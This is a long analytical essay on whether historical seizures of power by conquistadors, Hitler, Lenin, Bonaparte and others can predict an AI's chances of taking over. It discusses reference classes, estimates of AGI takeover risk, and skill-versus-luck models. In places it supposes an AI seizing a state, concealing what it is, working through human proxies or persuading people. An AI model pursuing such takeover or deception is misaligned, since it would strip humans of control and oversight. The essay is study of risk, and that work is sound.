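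When Kokotajlo checked his own predictions in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he found the least support for superior cunning, which is the one of his proposed advantages that a highly capable AI would be most likely to have. He had given a 65 per cent chance that the Aztecs lacked diplomatic cunning, and he judged the result "unclear". They made mistakes, such as failing to ambush the Spaniards on the causeways into the city, but he found it hard to say how unreasonable these were, and their intelligence-gathering was better than he had expected. He found more support for an advantage in military knowledge, concluding that the Aztecs knew much less about Spanish weapons and tactics than the Spaniards knew about Aztec ones. The Aztecs had to learn about cannons and cavalry by losing battles, and they never quite mastered pikes, which were probably their best chance of stopping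 the Spaniards.

Technology may also explain more than Kokotajlo allowed. After reading Prescott, he ranked horses first among the Spaniards' advantages and thought the small fleet they built on the lake around Tenochtitlan might have been necessary to win the war. One reader cited a military historian who put Native American military technology "thousands of years behind" that of comparable Old World societies. Kokotajlo had written that his conclusion would be even stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning or experience, presumably because slightly better weapons would then have been enough. This doesn't follow if the weapons were much better, or if the rest of the explanation is disease, local rivalries or luck.

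He did consider one case in which the side with better technology failed to take over. He guessed that the West's technological lead over Japan in the 1850s was at least as large as the conquistadors' lead over their victims, yet Japan modernised and kept its independence. He thought this was because there was no gap in experience, and therefore none in cunning. The argument needs more cases like this, which he didn't choose because someone had won. But no Western power seriously tried to conquer Japan in those years, so it isn't quite a failed conquest. The case also supports the importance of experience, which isn't what distinguishes a highly capable AI.

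Anyone who argues from Cortés's personal brilliance also has to trust what people have written about him. The historian Matthew Restall observes that almost every book on Cortés has tried to celebrate a hero or denounce an anti-hero, and both kinds of author have a reason to make him seem extraordinary.

Kokotajlo drew a stronger conclusion about AI than these cases support. He came to think that an AI could take over the world without being superintelligent, if it was roughly as far above our best and brightest as they are above average people. He reasoned that the gap between the conquistadors and their victims was surely smaller than that. But this compares a gap in intelligence with one he had himself attributed to experience and technology.

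### Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes a blunter version of the reply, which doesn't rely on a theory about the conquistadors. Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte each took over a state, and an AI would be more able than they were, so it could take over a state too. This is plausible if the AI would face the same situation and the same accidents, since extra skill would rarely make things worse. But its situation and accidents would be different, so the argument depends on how much of the men's success was due to their ability.

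The author replies that the usurpers' success can't have been pure luck, and that smarter people need less luck. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, which the author takes to show that he knew how to use one when it came. An AI could wait for its chance too. The author also argues from the usurpers' character. Most were unusually open about wanting power and ingenious in pursuing it, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Few people are that Machiavellian, and the author reasons that if the trait is vastly more common among dictators, they must have been "successfully optimizing for something". In a footnote, the author concedes that Bonaparte was more of an opportunist.

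This argument compares dictators with the general population, but to show that ruthless planning wins power, it would have to find more of it in successful plotters than in failed ones. Suppose that one person in a thousand has this kind of ambition, that only such people ever try to seize a state, and that chance alone decides which of them succeed. Every dictator would then have the trait, making it a thousand times more common among dictators than in the population, even though it didn't help them beat their rivals. The author accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, but doesn't compare them with those who succeed.

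Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made much the same argument earlier in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers loosely based on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thinks people wrongly picture AIs as nerds who are brilliant with technology and hopeless with people. Persuasion is a different skill from proving theorems, but he argues that a mind far beyond ours might equal or surpass the most charming human sociopaths at it. Hitler, he writes, used his oratory and his understanding of people's darkest prejudices to take over a continent. Alexander asks why we should expect superintelligences to do worse than "humans far less skilled than they".

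This is a stronger claim than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo put the AI he feared at or above the level of Cortés, while Alexander puts a superintelligence so far above Hitler that the comparison understates the danger. Alexander argues by analogy that an AI would have the relevant skill, comparing the gap between a superintelligence and us to the gap between us and lions. But he asserts without argument that Hitler succeeded through skill, and he doesn't discuss the state Germany was in.

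Alexander calls Hitler a "lower-bound" on how bad superintelligent persuaders can be. He says the same of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, for superintelligent programmers with internet access. Nakamoto published a design on a cryptography forum, kept some of the currency and became a multibillionaire. Each man's success is a bound on what such a system can do at its best, not on what we should expect it to do. Before Nakamoto, the distinguished cryptographer David Chaum designed a kind of digital money and founded a company to sell it, which went bankrupt in 1998. Hitler himself fell short of the bound in 1923, when he tried to seize power in Munich and was imprisoned.

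## The third position: no set of human cases fits an AI well

Critics and defenders disagree about which human attempts to count, but both assume that a complete count of the right ones would give a fair idea of an AI's chances. A third camp doubts that any set of human cases would. It can appeal to the reference class problem, an old problem in the philosophy of probability that also affects much more ordinary predictions.

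### One case, many classes

On the eve of his coup in November 1799, Bonaparte was a French general who had left his army behind in Egypt. Two of the five members of the government were in on his plot, and his brother presided over the lower house of parliament. Plots by generals presumably succeed at a different rate from plots with allies inside the government, so it's unclear what his chances were. This is an example of the reference class problem, which arises because any single case belongs to many classes and the outcome can have a different frequency in each.

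Knowing more frequencies doesn't always help. Suppose that 50 of 100 plots by insiders succeeded, that 10 of 100 plots by foreigners did, and that ten plots belong to both groups. Those ten could all have succeeded or all have failed without changing either total, so the totals alone don't determine a foreign insider's chances.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer who follows this advice sets a driver's premium from the claims of drivers of her age in her town, who resemble her more than drivers in general do. He doesn't also require the same birthday and make of car, because almost nobody would be left. Each extra condition makes the class more like the case in question, but leaves fewer members to count.

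The upper-tail reply follows half of this advice, since it puts a highly capable AI in the narrower class of skilled usurpers. But a narrow class can replace a wide one only if its success rate is known, and nobody knows how often the most skilled usurpers won. Even if historians could rank everyone's ability fairly, very few people would be near the top. If the three ablest had all won, that would be weak evidence of a high success rate, because a true rate of one in two would still produce three wins out of three one time in eight. So defenders of the reply have good reason to distrust the general rate, but no reliable number to replace it.

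It might seem that we could avoid all this by treating the chance of an AI takeover as a personal degree of belief. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that this doesn't work. People usually see the problem as one for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within a class. Hájek claims that versions of the other main accounts of probability face variants of it:

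- The classical account divides the possibilities into equally likely ones, but someone has to choose how to divide them.
- The logical account measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, and the answer depends on which evidence we include.
- The propensity account treats probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, but we can describe the same event as the product of many different set-ups.
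- The subjectivist account treats probability as degree of belief, and then needs some rule about which facts should shape the belief.

Some versions of these accounts escape the problem, but Hájek thinks they leave it unclear why probabilities should guide decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't answer the hard question of which objective considerations should constrain that belief. Someone who gives AI takeover a 10 per cent chance still has to explain why the figure isn't 1 or 60 per cent.

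The reference class problem is milder when someone makes many predictions at once, as a bank does when it scores thousands of borrowers. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can then reduce the problem efficiently, although they cannot solve it for any one individual. An AI's first serious attempt to seize a state would be an individual case, without thousands of others to average over.

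### Five candidate classes

The table below compares five classes that people might use for an AI that tried to take power.

| Class | What it selects on | What it suggests | Where an AI doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who tried to seize power | Making an attempt | Probably low odds, though many failures left no record | Most of these people had ordinary abilities |
| Skilled contenders, whether they won or lost | Ability | Better odds than an average plotter's, by an unknown amount | The ablest of them was still within the human range |
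| Insiders who already held office or commanded troops | Position | Better odds than an outsider's | An AI has no rank or soldiers unless people give it some |
| Invaders with superior technology | Equipment | A small force sometimes conquers a large state and sometimes fails | An AI would start inside the society, on machines that its opponents built |
| One species displacing another | A gap in general intelligence | Extinction for some species, survival for many others | Humans spread without any plan to displace other animals, which had not designed them |

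None of these classes is obviously the right one, and the choice makes a large difference. The right class may also change over time. An AI with no authority looks like an outsider, but it would look more like an insider after a government had put it in charge of army logistics. James Miller's essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives a human example. In 1644 a Ming general let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help him fight rebels who had taken Beijing. The Manchus beat the rebels, then stayed and ruled China. Anyone who had classed the Manchus as invaders before that battle would have missed that a defender was about to let them in.

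The class of insiders is also the only one whose relevance people can control. If an AI's chances of taking power depend heavily on its position, then they depend on what authority people give it, which past frequencies can't predict.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made the most systematic attempt to put numbers on several reference classes. He studied the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work, once it becomes superhuman. He used six classes, none of which consists of human usurpers: the rise of a more intelligent species, known threats of human extinction, the power of governments and companies, earlier inventions, current AI systems, and product defects. Depending on how he combined them, his estimate of the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

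He also estimated the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control at 5 to 60 per cent. Replying to a reader's comment on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he explained that this measures how much of the future will depend on what AI systems do, and that humans might still be telling those systems what to do. The range is therefore not a probability of takeover.

The argument about Cortés comes up again in the species class. We could look at what humans did to other animals, or at what newly capable species usually do. Humans have been exceptionally successful, so using only their record looks like selecting on the outcome. A defender of using the human record would answer that an AI smarter than us belongs with the smartest species so far. Freitas-Groff included both the human record and versions adjusted for the fact that humans are exceptional, and his figures for the share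 of species driven extinct range from 0 to 67 per cent.

Even within one reference class, the estimate depends heavily on the method of averaging. For the share of resources that a newly capable species takes over, his weighted arithmetic mean was about 6 per cent. His weighted geometric mean, which very small values pull down sharply, was 0.014 per cent, more than 400 times lower.

One reader suggested that the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived was a closer match. Those species lived more like us than mammoths did, so they competed with us more directly. Freitas-Groff found that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of perhaps one of about 18 other species in our genus, but that much of the literature attributes most of those extinctions to climate change. He thought the evidence was too unclear to produce a number, but it led him to give more weight to the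 general species class. This is an example of Reichenbach's trade-off, because the class that most closely resembled the case also had the worst data.

Critics of this kind of exercise call it reference-class tennis, because each side keeps proposing a class that favours its own conclusion. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and it is useful to know which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his own data, the more weight people put on what humans did to animals, the more they should worry about AI. I think he is right, but the benefit is modest, because knowing what the disagreement depends on doesn't settle it.

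### Beyond the human range

The third camp's strongest argument is that a superhuman AI would be outside the range of human ability, so we couldn't use even a perfect record of every human plot to predict how a plot by such an AI would turn out.

Suppose that such a record existed, and that success rates were 1 per cent for ordinary plotters, 3 per cent for able ones and 9 per cent for brilliant ones. If the rate kept tripling with each step up in ability, an actor one step beyond the best humans would succeed 27 per cent of the time, and an actor two steps beyond, 81 per cent. But the tripling has to stop somewhere, since no rate can exceed 100 per cent, and the rate might level off at 10 per cent because the rest depends on circumstances. It could even fall, if people united against a rival who was obviously cleverer than any of them. All of these possibilities fit the human record equally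 well.

If no set of human cases fits an AI well, arguments from usurpers are weaker for optimists and pessimists alike. An optimist might argue that most usurpers fail, so an AI probably would too, and a pessimist might argue that Napoleon succeeded, so something cleverer than Napoleon probably would too. Both arguments assume that the human pattern extends beyond humans. Either side needs a theory of why ability leads to power and whether it still does beyond the human range.

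People don't always apply the argument evenly. Someone might dismiss the low success rate of past plotters because superintelligence is different, and then cite Cortés as evidence that it would win. If the difference makes the failures irrelevant to the odds, it makes the successes irrelevant too. Sceptics also complain that "AI is different" can protect a belief from any evidence, because a superhuman system can be said to differ from every precedent in whatever way the argument requires.

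I find this complaint persuasive against some uses of the argument, but not against the argument itself, because the complaint doesn't show that the human pattern continues. It does suggest a test: a person who says that an AI is too different from past usurpers should be able to say which difference matters and what would happen without it. For example, a reader of Freitas-Groff's figures objected that they could create a false sense of security, because a superintelligence might threaten all carbon-based life, perhaps by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to protect its machinery. That difference is at least specific, but it is a reason to expect a takeover to have worse consequences, and is little help in judging whether one would succeed.

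Human history can also be useful without supplying a success rate. Freitas-Groff points out that theories about AI often imply things about other intelligent agents. For example, one common theory holds that agents with very different goals will still tend to seek resources and protect themselves, because doing so helps with almost any goal. If this is true of intelligent agents in general, it should hold for humans and human organisations, and historians can check whether it does. If the theory failed for every agent we know of, it would be a poor guide to AI.

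### What an imperfect precedent can still show

Kokotajlo, whose essay on the conquistadors features heavily in this dispute, has also criticised how people use the term "outside view". It originally meant predicting a case from the statistics of similar cases (a reference class) instead of from its own details. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he complained that people now used it for many other things, including deferring to experts and feeling that an idea sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses involved reference classes, and worried that the rest gained undeserved credibility from the term's good reputation. He recommended dropping the term and naming the actual method.

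He described analogy, one of the methods he named, as like a reference class but with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the similarities weaker. By that definition, Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso are analogies. He also gave "I don't think there are any good reference classes for AGI" as an example of a clear statement, though he didn't say it was his own view. Somebody had told him that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise of AI to superhuman ability) must rely on the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases to learn from.

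Several readers wanted to keep the phrase "outside view". A reviewer thought that banning it was too absolutist, and that asking people what they meant would be enough. Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but kept his own position. Another reader helpfully suggested using "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms. If the third camp is right, we can't estimate an AI's odds from patterns in human usurpation, and must mainly study what winning a state requires and whether an AI could supply it. That kind of reasoning has no track record on takeovers, so it also deserves some suspicion.

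Defenders of the precedents can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a precedent refutes the claim that a takeover is impossible, however little the usurper resembled an AI.

Miller's essay is strongest when read this way, because his cases of takeover go well beyond conquerors. They include the East India Company, a trading firm that ended up governing much of India; Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while feeding false readings to the monitoring systems; and Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI in 2023, five days after its board removed him. These cases show that someone can gain or keep power without resembling Napoleon. Several of these routes also seem more natural for software than leading an army.

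The same variety makes the collection useless for estimating odds. Miller doesn't count the trading companies that never governed anyone, the computer worms that achieved nothing, or the fired executives who never got their jobs back. He concludes that a superintelligence wouldn't have to repeat any of his cases exactly, and need only follow "the same underlying geometry of advantage and dependence" to be catastrophic. With "need only", he moves from claiming that this pattern can lead to catastrophe to making a claim about how often it does.

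An AI that could do everything Cortés did could copy him and use its extra ability only where that helped, but the defenders also tend to overlook that much of what he did worked because of how other people responded to him. The Tlaxcalans could fight him, negotiate with him and march beside him, and they had no reason to suspect he was anything other than a man with soldiers. People might respond very differently to a machine that offered them the same alliance, and might refuse terms they would have accepted from a human. An AI could hide what it was or work through a human proxy, as some defenders expect. That would bring it closer to the historical cases, but if it used a proxy, it would depend on someone who could betray it.

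## How much success reveals about skill when luck also counts

Even if the third camp is wrong and human usurpers are a fair comparison for an AI, the upper-tail reply still assumes that the winners won largely through skill. Winning is an unreliable sign of skill when luck also counts, and a small model can quantify how unreliable it is.

### A model of skill and luck

Give everyone who tries to seize power a score, X, that combines skill, s, with luck, l:

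X = √a × s + √(1−a) × l

Skill and luck both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero. Both are measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. About one contender in 44 has skill more than two standard deviations above average, and about one in 740 more than three. Skill and luck are independent, so able contenders are no luckier than the rest. For now, luck (l) covers everything except skill, including favourable circumstances as well as chance events.

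The number a is skill's share of the variation in scores. If a were 0, the contest would be a lottery, and if it were 1, the most skilled contestant would always win. In American gambling law, a lot can also depend on whether skill or chance predominates in a game. In a paper on fantasy sports, Getty, Li and colleagues (2018) explain that "skill" in this legal context usually means how much the players' actions or traits influence the outcome, compared with random elements.

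The square roots keep the spread of X the same for every value of a. An attempt succeeds if X is above 3.09, which happens for one contender in a thousand. That rate and the two values of a used below are assumptions.

Winners' average score is about 3.37, which is the height of the bell curve at the 3.09 cutoff (0.00337) divided by the 0.001 chance of scoring above it. Most winners therefore score only slightly above the cutoff. Multiplying 3.37 by √a gives their average skill, and multiplying it by √(1−a) gives their average luck.

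If a is 0.25, the average winner is about 1.7 standard deviations above average in skill and 2.9 above average in luck. That level of skill puts him in roughly the top 5 per cent of contenders. If a is 0.75, he is about 2.9 standard deviations above average in skill and 1.7 above average in luck.

Suppose a newcomer is exactly as skilled as the average winner, but his luck is still undetermined. If a is 0.25, his skill adds 0.84 to his score, so luck has to add the other 2.25. Luck is multiplied by 0.87 in the score, so he needs luck of at least 2.6, which has a chance of about 0.5 per cent. If a is 0.75, his skill adds 2.53, luck of 1.13 is enough, and he succeeds about 13 per cent of the time.

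These chances are 5 and 130 times the ordinary contender's, so skill helps a lot in both cases. But they are still much lower than biographies suggest. In the first case, about 46 of every thousand contenders are at least as skilled as the average winner, and on average only one of the thousand wins.

### Regression to the mean

The gap between a winner's success and a newcomer's modest chances is a form of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If all the winners tried again, they would keep their skill, but their luck would average zero. Their average score would fall from 3.37 to 0.84 if a is 0.25, and to 2.53 if a is 0.75. About 1 per cent of them would win again in the first case and about 21 per cent in the second. Both rates are higher than the newcomer's because some winners are much more skilled than the average winner and account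 for a large share of the repeat wins.

In this model, a is also the correlation between one person's scores in two separate attempts, so it can be measured wherever people try repeatedly under similar conditions. A record company can compare a band's successive singles, but historians lack this kind of evidence for usurpers, who seldom make two comparable attempts.

Chart success in pop music regresses a lot toward the mean. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts that appeared in the main American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40th to 45th. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single. The paper gives "Gangnam Style", the viral song by the Korean performer PSY, as an example of a hit that nobody should have expected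 the singer to repeat.

In the normal model, a higher score always implies more skill on average, even if only slightly more. But the chart data suggest that the very highest performers can be *less* promising than those just below them. The model may therefore overestimate the skill of famous winners in fields where success makes further success more likely.

### Actors far above the winners

In the model, an AI's chance of success depends greatly on whether it only matches the famous winners in skill, which was enough for Kokotajlo's argument, or far exceeds them, as Scott Alexander expected. The table gives the chance of success for contenders at different levels of skill.

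| Skill, in standard deviations above average | How many contenders are at least this skilled | Chance of success if a = 0.25 | Chance of success if a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.02% | almost zero |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 3% | 16% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 10% | 77% |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 46% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10²³ | 99% | practically 100% |

So an AI that only matched the winners' skill would not match their record, but one that greatly exceeded it might do nearly as well as the biographies suggest. A contender needs a skill of 3.09/√a for an even chance of success. This is about 3.6 if a is 0.75, not far above the average winner, and about 6.2 if a is 0.25, which is 4.5 standard deviations above him. The defenders therefore face a trade-off, because the luckier the winners were, the easier it is to match their skill and the less matching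 it helps.

Defenders can also point out that a may be low because the contenders were about equally skilled, even if skill has a large effect. Liu and Tsay describe work from the 1970s by James March, a theorist of organisations, on the careers of school superintendents in Wisconsin. Selection had already removed the weaker candidates, so the rest differed little in skill, and their later careers looked almost random. Generals and party leaders have also been through a lot of selection before they try to take a state. Luck might therefore decide which of them wins, even though someone far more skilled would beat them all.

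The result also depends on how often attempts succeed. If one contender in ten succeeded instead of one in a thousand, the bar would drop to 1.28. With a = 0.25, a newcomer with the average winner's skill would succeed 17 per cent of the time, and one with a skill of 4 about 80 per cent of the time. Anyone using the model has to decide what counts as an attempt, as Kokotajlo did when he counted expeditions.

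The AI's skill is the hardest number to estimate. The scale is based on how much human contenders differ in whatever wins power, and nobody has measured those differences. We can't tell from an AI's results on mathematics or programming tests whether its skill should be 2, 6 or 10.

### What if luck has the last word?

The 99 per cent figure depends on the assumption that enough skill can make up for any amount of bad luck. Some critics hold that success also needs an opening that skill can't create. If they are right, the assumption fails, because no contender's chance of success can exceed q, the chance of an opening.

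Suppose q, the chance of getting an opening, is 5 per cent whatever a contender's skill. To keep the overall success rate at one in a thousand, contenders with an opening must succeed one time in fifty, which lowers the bar to 2.05. If a is 0.25, the chance of success is now 2.4 per cent at a skill of 4, 4.3 per cent at 6, and 5 per cent at 10, down from 99 per cent at 10 previously.

Even if we knew exactly how skilled the famous usurpers were, we could not tell which version of the model is right. The average winner's skill is about 1.2 in the version with openings, and the version without openings gives the same figure if a is about 0.13. But a contender with skill of 10 would succeed 5 per cent of the time in the first version and about 70 per cent of the time in the second. The most important question for AI is how often such a contender would succeed, and to answer it we would need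 to know whether great skill ever succeeded without an opening and whether it could create one.

Returns to skill may also flatten near the top of the human range, as the third camp warns. If skill beyond 4 adds nothing, no AI's chance of success would exceed 10 per cent when a is 0.25, or 77 per cent when a is 0.75.

How much success reveals about skill also depends on how often extreme luck occurs. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms, half with high skill and half with low. Each firm's performance was its skill plus a noise term that stayed the same for the firm's whole life, and in each period new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When the noise was normally distributed, so that extreme luck practically never occurred, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. When the noise came from a long-tailed distribution, so that extreme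 luck occurred now and then, the share rose at first and then fell back towards half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were therefore less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived 20, because only firms with extreme performance lasted that long, and nearly all extreme performance came from extreme luck.

Using their long-tailed distribution in the model of usurpers, with the weights for a = 0.25, raises the bar for one success in a thousand from 3.09 to about 276. Skill of 10 then raises the chance of success only from 0.100 per cent to 0.102 per cent. The distribution is an extreme choice because its variance is infinite, and it seems wrong for most seizures of power, where a plotter may need only a few battalions to stay in their barracks. It seems to fit conquests that coincided with a great epidemic somewhat better.

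In the same simulations, selection worked well even with long-tailed luck when Denrell, Liu and Le Mens drew new noise in every period, because survivors had to pass many separate tests. Cortés won seven pitched battles before he first reached the Aztec capital. Those wins are good evidence of skill if his luck in each battle was independent, but they are closer to a single test if the same advantages, such as horses and divided enemies, helped him in all seven.

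Winning can also be evidence of recklessness. Liu and Tsay describe another of March's models, in which many firms compete for first place and the winner tends to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. Suppose half of all usurpers are cautious and half are gamblers, and both groups are equally skilled, but the gamblers' scores vary 50 per cent more. With the bar at 3.09, gamblers succeed about 2 per cent of the time and cautious usurpers 0.1 per cent, so about 95 per cent of the winners are gamblers. Someone who studied only the winners might mistake boldness for exceptional skill, even though about 98 per cent of the gamblers failed.

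Political foresight can mislead in the same way. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that a person who correctly forecasts an extreme event, such as a big hit, may be a poor forecaster. Someone who predicts a revolution every year will be right when one comes, and may look like the only person who understood the situation.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can rerun the French Revolution to see whether Bonaparte comes out on top again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did something like this with pop songs in an experiment known as Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

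Researchers built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruits from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who saw no counts.

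In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. The same song could also do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Better songs still did better on average. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

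Salganik, Dodds and Watts concluded that when people influence each other there are limits to prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". Experts may fail to predict hits because the outcome isn't settled in advance, rather than because they are incompetent. But someone looking back at only one of the experimental worlds would see wide agreement about which songs were good and might think the result had been inevitable.

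A seizure of power is somewhat like this, because officers and officials often want to join whoever they think everyone else will join. The experiment is therefore some evidence that several capable men could have ended up ruling France and that a small early lead might have decided which of them did. The evidence is fairly strong for its kind, since the experiment used random assignment and real choices.

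The song experiment is much weaker evidence about what an AI could do. Downloading a song carries no risk, while joining a coup can get someone killed. The songs also couldn't respond to their situation, whereas a usurper who is losing support can bribe a general or postpone his plans. All the songs came from the ordinary range of unknown bands. The best of them never did very badly, but a far better song might have won in all eight worlds.

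### When success feeds on itself

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, concluded that the most successful people in a group can be less skilled than those just behind them.

Their model is a game of 50 rounds, in which each player's chance of success depends partly on skill and partly on how earlier rounds went. Players differ in how strongly past results affect them. According to a summary on the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, the players who won all 50 rounds were not the most skilled. The most skilled averaged about 40 wins, and skill declined among players who won more than that.

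Suppose Ann and Beth each play 50 rounds of a game. Ann would win half of her rounds unaided, but each win raises her chance in the next round to 95 per cent. Her chance of winning all 50 is about 4 per cent. Beth wins 70 per cent of her rounds regardless of earlier results. She is clearly the better player, but her chance of winning all 50 is about one in 56 million. So a perfect record suggests a player like Ann, whose wins make further wins more likely.

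Gaining power often makes it easier to gain more. When Cortés defeated the force that had come to arrest him, he took its survivors into his own army, which made his next victory more likely. We may therefore learn more from an unbroken rise about how quickly victories build on each other than about the person who won them. But a usurper who rose this way can still be dangerous, and if early wins add up quickly, an AI of only moderate skill could also gain a great deal of power after a good start.

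The result depends on Liu and Tsay's stated assumption that players differ less in skill than in how strongly their earlier success leads to more success. That may be true of ambitious generals, although nobody has measured it. It would be false of a contest between those generals and an AI far more skilled than any of them. Liu and Tsay cite a study in which the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less, so the pattern also appears outside simulations. But earnings partly reflect inherited advantages, and the study concerned ordinary human differences in ability.

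This line of research also offers the defenders some support. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) examines when success after an early failure is more impressive than success all the way through. In one of its examples, half of a group are able, and 60 per cent of the able succeed in the first period, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Success then makes the next attempt easier for both groups, and about 64 per cent of the people who succeed twice are able. Failure makes the next attempt harder. If the able then recover half of the time and the others only 5 per cent of the time, 87 per cent of those who come back from failure are able.

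A reanalysis of the Music Lab data found the same pattern. Songs that started badly were of higher quality than songs that started well and reached the same final share. Among Canadian hockey players who reached the top league, those whom selectors had passed over for the junior league scored more and earned more than those who had been picked.

Hitler and Lenin look like underdogs because Hitler failed in Munich in 1923 and Lenin failed for years. But if the situation had improved so much by their later attempts that a mediocre politician could have won too, their comebacks are weak evidence of skill. The model also starts from people who succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how many able people failed once and never recovered.

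### A thousand simulated careers

In *Talent vs Luck*, Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) make the stronger claim that the most talented people almost never reach the greatest success, because luckier people of average talent overtake them.

The simulation followed 1,000 people over a working life of 40 years. Talent ranged from 0 to 1, following a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone started with 10 units of capital, which represented success. Five hundred events, half of them lucky and half unlucky, moved at random among people who stayed in place. An unlucky event halved a person's capital, regardless of talent. A lucky event doubled it, but only with a probability equal to the person's talent.

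In one typical run, the richest person ended with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with less than one unit. Over 100 runs, the greatest fortune was 40,960 units, and its owner had a talent of 0.60. People with talent above 0.8 ended up richest in only 3 per cent of the runs. Even so, the most talented people averaged about 63 units, compared with 33 for people of average talent.

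The headline result is weaker evidence for the importance of luck than it seems. Only about 2 per cent of the population have talent above 0.8, so they would rarely finish first even if talent helped them a lot. Pluchino and colleagues treat the distribution of talent among the winners as if it were the chance of winning at each level of talent, and take its fall at high levels as proof that luck matters more. Biographies of usurpers encourage people to confuse the same two probabilities. The curve that Pluchino and colleagues fitted to 10,000 further runs implies that a person with talent of 0.9 was about four times as likely to finish first as someone with average talent, and that people above 0.8 won about 7 per cent of the time, not 3. They accept that a talented individual has the better chance, and that average people dominate the top because there are so many more of them. To predict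 how an unusually able contender would do, we need the individual's chance.

The model also assumes much of what critics of the usurper argument want to prove. In it, talent lets people exploit lucky events but never cause them or avoid unlucky ones. Even someone with perfect talent would end up exactly where he started if he met equal numbers of lucky and unlucky events. This is the ceiling q in another form. The simulation therefore illustrates the belief that skill can't create openings, but it is no evidence for that belief. Pluchino and colleagues even advise people to broaden their activities and meet others so as to run into more lucky events, which their simulated people can't do.

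The scale of talent also stops at 1, so the best possible person seizes lucky chances only two-thirds more often than the average one. The simulation includes nobody far beyond the human range. Its people don't compete for the same prize, since one person's doubling takes nothing from the others, while a usurper can win only if those in power lose it.

Skill matters more in a model with opponents. *Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success* (2020) simulates a dice game between players with different strategies. Luck still matters greatly, as winners typically had better dice than the other players. But the weakest strategy could win only when its own luck was good and its opponents' luck was bad, while more talented players could stay successful through very long runs of bad luck. Talent could also affect how often a player ended up in situations where luck decided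 the outcome. Similarly, a usurper with good judgement can refuse an unnecessary battle, which nobody in Pluchino's simulation can do.

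## How far skill decided real seizures of power, and how far circumstance

We need history to judge how much of any real seizure of power was due to skill, because models of skill and luck can't settle that, and people have long disagreed about the history. In *The Prince*, a handbook for rulers written around 1513, Machiavelli argued that fortune gave the great founders of states, such as Moses, Cyrus of Persia, Romulus and Theseus, only an opportunity. Cyrus, for instance, needed Persians who resented the rule of the Medes, and Medes who had gone soft after a long peace. Machiavelli thought Cyrus needed both this opportunity and his own abilities to succeed.

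Critics who think that skill can't make up for a missing opening are making much the same claim as Machiavelli, but his evidence for it is thin. At least two of his four founders are legendary, and he picked all four because they had succeeded. He doesn't mention any Persian who was as able as Cyrus but born in contented times, and nobody would have written a biography of such a man.

### Cesare Borgia

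Machiavelli's next example, Cesare Borgia, is more useful because Machiavelli admired him and he lost. Cesare was the son of Pope Alexander VI, who obtained French troops for him. With those troops and some hired captains, several from the powerful Orsini family, Cesare conquered the Romagna, a region of small lordships in northern Italy. He came to distrust the captains, so he made peace with them, invited them to the town of Senigallia and had them killed. He put a harsh governor in charge of the Romagna to restore order. Once people hated the governor, Cesare had him executed and left his body in a public square, cut in two.

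Machiavelli, then a Florentine diplomat, was at Cesare's court during the killings at Senigallia. He lists four precautions that Cesare took against his father's death, when a hostile new pope might try to take everything back:

- He killed as many as he could of the lords whose land he had taken.
- He won over the nobles of Rome.
- He built up a party among the cardinals who would elect the next pope.
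- He tried to conquer enough territory to survive an attack without help.

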